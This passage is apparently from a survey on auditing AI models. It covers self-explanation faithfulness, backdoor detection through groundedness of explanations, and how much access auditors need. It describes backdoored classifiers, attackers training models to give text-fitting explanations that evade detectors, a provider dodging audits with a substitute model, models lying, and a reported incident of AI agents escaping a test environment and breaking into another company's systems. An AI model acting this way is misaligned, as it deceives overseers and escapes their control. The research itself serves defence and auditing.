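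Tools that read the model's internal state without measuring its effect on the answer made little difference. Their output mostly reflected what the input contained. In one scenario, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's field scores, but about 2% or less for these tools.

### Do stated reasons predict other answers?

A reason can help an auditor even if it doesn't describe the model's calculation, as long as it predicts how the model would answer similar questions. If the lender's model gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, the auditor expects it to approve the same person with a higher income.

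*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differ in at most two features. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, once without its stated reason and once with it.

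The improvement is measured as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If reasons raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 30% of the errors. In the experiment, each model's average was between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that included human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

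Most of this benefit doesn't require the audited model to explain itself. Mayne and colleagues also replaced the model's reasons with those of a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own reasons removed 35.9% of the errors and the replacements removed 31.7%. Across the five families, replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit by having its own language model suggest reasons for the labels it receives.

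Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. If gender is the feature under audit, these two cases are a responsive pair, and they show an effect of gender that the explanation leaves out. The auditor would have to repeat both queries to rule out chance, since each model answered each question only once.

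Randomness also limits how well any explanation can do. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even someone who always knew the most likely answer could remove only 77.8% of the errors for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual explanations removed about 35% for both models, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. They note that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

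An auditor can instead work out the reasons by experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model investigates another. The investigator looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and after the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 replies.

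A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. The resulting explanation may still miss other causes, so Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. The auditor measures these effects entirely through queries and doesn't have to trust the model's descriptions of itself.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the output of three tools that read a model's internal state. None of the tools helped it predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. This agrees with the results from the planted rules, where similar tools added little. They didn't test gradients, the one kind of internal evidence that had helped there.

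The two studies disagree on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues think they do, because a model's own reasons did slightly better than the replacements. Karvonen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The tasks and models differ, so both results may be right, but neither suggests that a model's self-knowledge gives an auditor a large advantage.

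### Using reasons to detect a backdoor

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use a model's reasons without assuming they are true. A classifier with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a rare word, and then gives the label an attacker wants. An auditor who has to guess the trigger is unlikely to find it, as with other rare behaviour. Liu and Zou avoid this problem by checking each input as it arrives, so the auditor receives the trigger whenever someone uses it.

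In their method, Groundedness Drift, the auditor asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reason. The auditor then calculates the share of the summary's main words that appear in the input, and how closely the summary resembles any one clause of the input. If both numbers are low, the auditor flags the input for review. This works because a trigger often changes the label even though nothing in the text supports the new one. To choose the cutoff, the auditor needs a few hundred ordinary inputs (256 in the experiments) and accepts flagging about 5% of ordinary traffic.

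Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on five datasets with four types of trigger, for a total of 40 combinations. Without the audit, at least 98.7% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label. With the audit, in 37 of the combinations, at most 1.9% received that label and escaped detection. The worst result was for one type of trigger in news articles, where 50.3% escaped with Qwen and 1% with Mistral.

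The comparison method, BBCaL, uses only labels and checks whether they stay the same when the auditor edits the input. It typically missed more than 99% of the attacks, partly because many of its scores were tied at the cutoff. But labels may contain more information than this miss rate suggests. For one type of attack on news articles, BBCaL's AUC was 0.075 (guessing gives 0.5), so it nearly always ranked triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of 0.925. An auditor with no examples of triggered inputs wouldn't know to reverse it, but could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores.

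The attacker can also train the model to give reasons that fit the text. When Liu and Zou did this with Qwen on news articles, the AUC of Groundedness Drift fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. Between 69% and 92% of attacks succeeded even when the auditor flagged 10% of clean inputs.

A second check is designed for this situation. The model has to quote its evidence, and the auditor then asks it to classify the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. The input is suspicious if the quotes or the separate parts get a different label, or if the text keeps its label without the quotes. The auditor flags the input if these signs are stronger than a cutoff based on ordinary inputs. This check reduced the share of successful attacks to between 46% and 63% at the same 10% limit. It still relies on the compromised model to judge its own evidence, and the quotes may contain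 the trigger.

A detector like this can be useful without certifying anything. If it catches all 300 triggered inputs in a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of inputs with that trigger in that model. A certificate would have to limit the chance of a miss for every model the attacker might have trained, and the adapted explanations show that this chance can be very high.

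If the detector finds nothing, the auditor still can't conclude that the model is clean, since a model with a backdoor gives ordinary reasons until someone uses the trigger. An alarm isn't proof of a backdoor either. If 100 of 100,000 inputs contain a trigger, and the detector catches 99% of them but also flags 3% of the others, it will raise about 3,100 alarms, only 99 of them real. Liu and Zou therefore call explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and recommend sending flagged inputs to a human reviewer.

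### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The two positions are compatible, and they leave open which audits need more access and how much it helps.

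Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network as the auditor and varied its size, the number of queries it could use, and its access to the audited model. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's output. Higher levels added scores or word probabilities, then the values in the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

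The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap of small classifiers from up to 100 queries. The second was to detect a provider that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to decide whether a reply from one of four large language models was a lie. The table shows how each resource affected the results.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger auditing network |
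|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger networks | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Switched responses | AUC rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 | Little gain beyond about 100 queries | Little gain |
| Lies | AUC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each one after it | AUC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them | AUC rises by at most 0.035 |

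Access adds little in the first task because the parity gap depends only on the model's outputs. The auditing network was also trained on 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps. A real auditor is unlikely to have such a collection, so it would probably need more queries than the network did.

In the second task, an auditor that saw only labels did no better than guessing, however many queries it used. Access to scores and hidden layers helped because their values came from the wrong input and so didn't match the query. A provider could avoid detection by running a substitute model on the correct input, since the hidden layers would then match. The experiment therefore doesn't show that access to hidden layers would catch a provider that keeps a separate model for audits.

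More data could almost replace access in the third task. An auditor with 3,000 examples but no access to hidden layers reached an average AUC of 0.90, and one with 100 examples and access to one hidden layer reached 0.92. With both 3,000 examples and one hidden layer, the AUC was 0.98. The results also depended on the model. The AUC from the text of the replies alone was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma.

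These auditors learned from models instructed to lie, and the auditors did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, the auditors of Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditors were learning details specific to the lies in their training data.

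The measurements support Casper and colleagues for some audits but not for others. An auditor of a parity gap gains more from extra queries than from internal access. For switched responses, labels alone are useless and internal access helps. For planted rules, gradients improve predictions by about 3 to 5 points when the model's reasons are false or missing, but true reasons help more than any internal tool. None of these gains is guaranteed to hold for a new model or a provider that adapts.

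Some investigators have lacked even black-box access to the most important model in their investigation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working through seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved.
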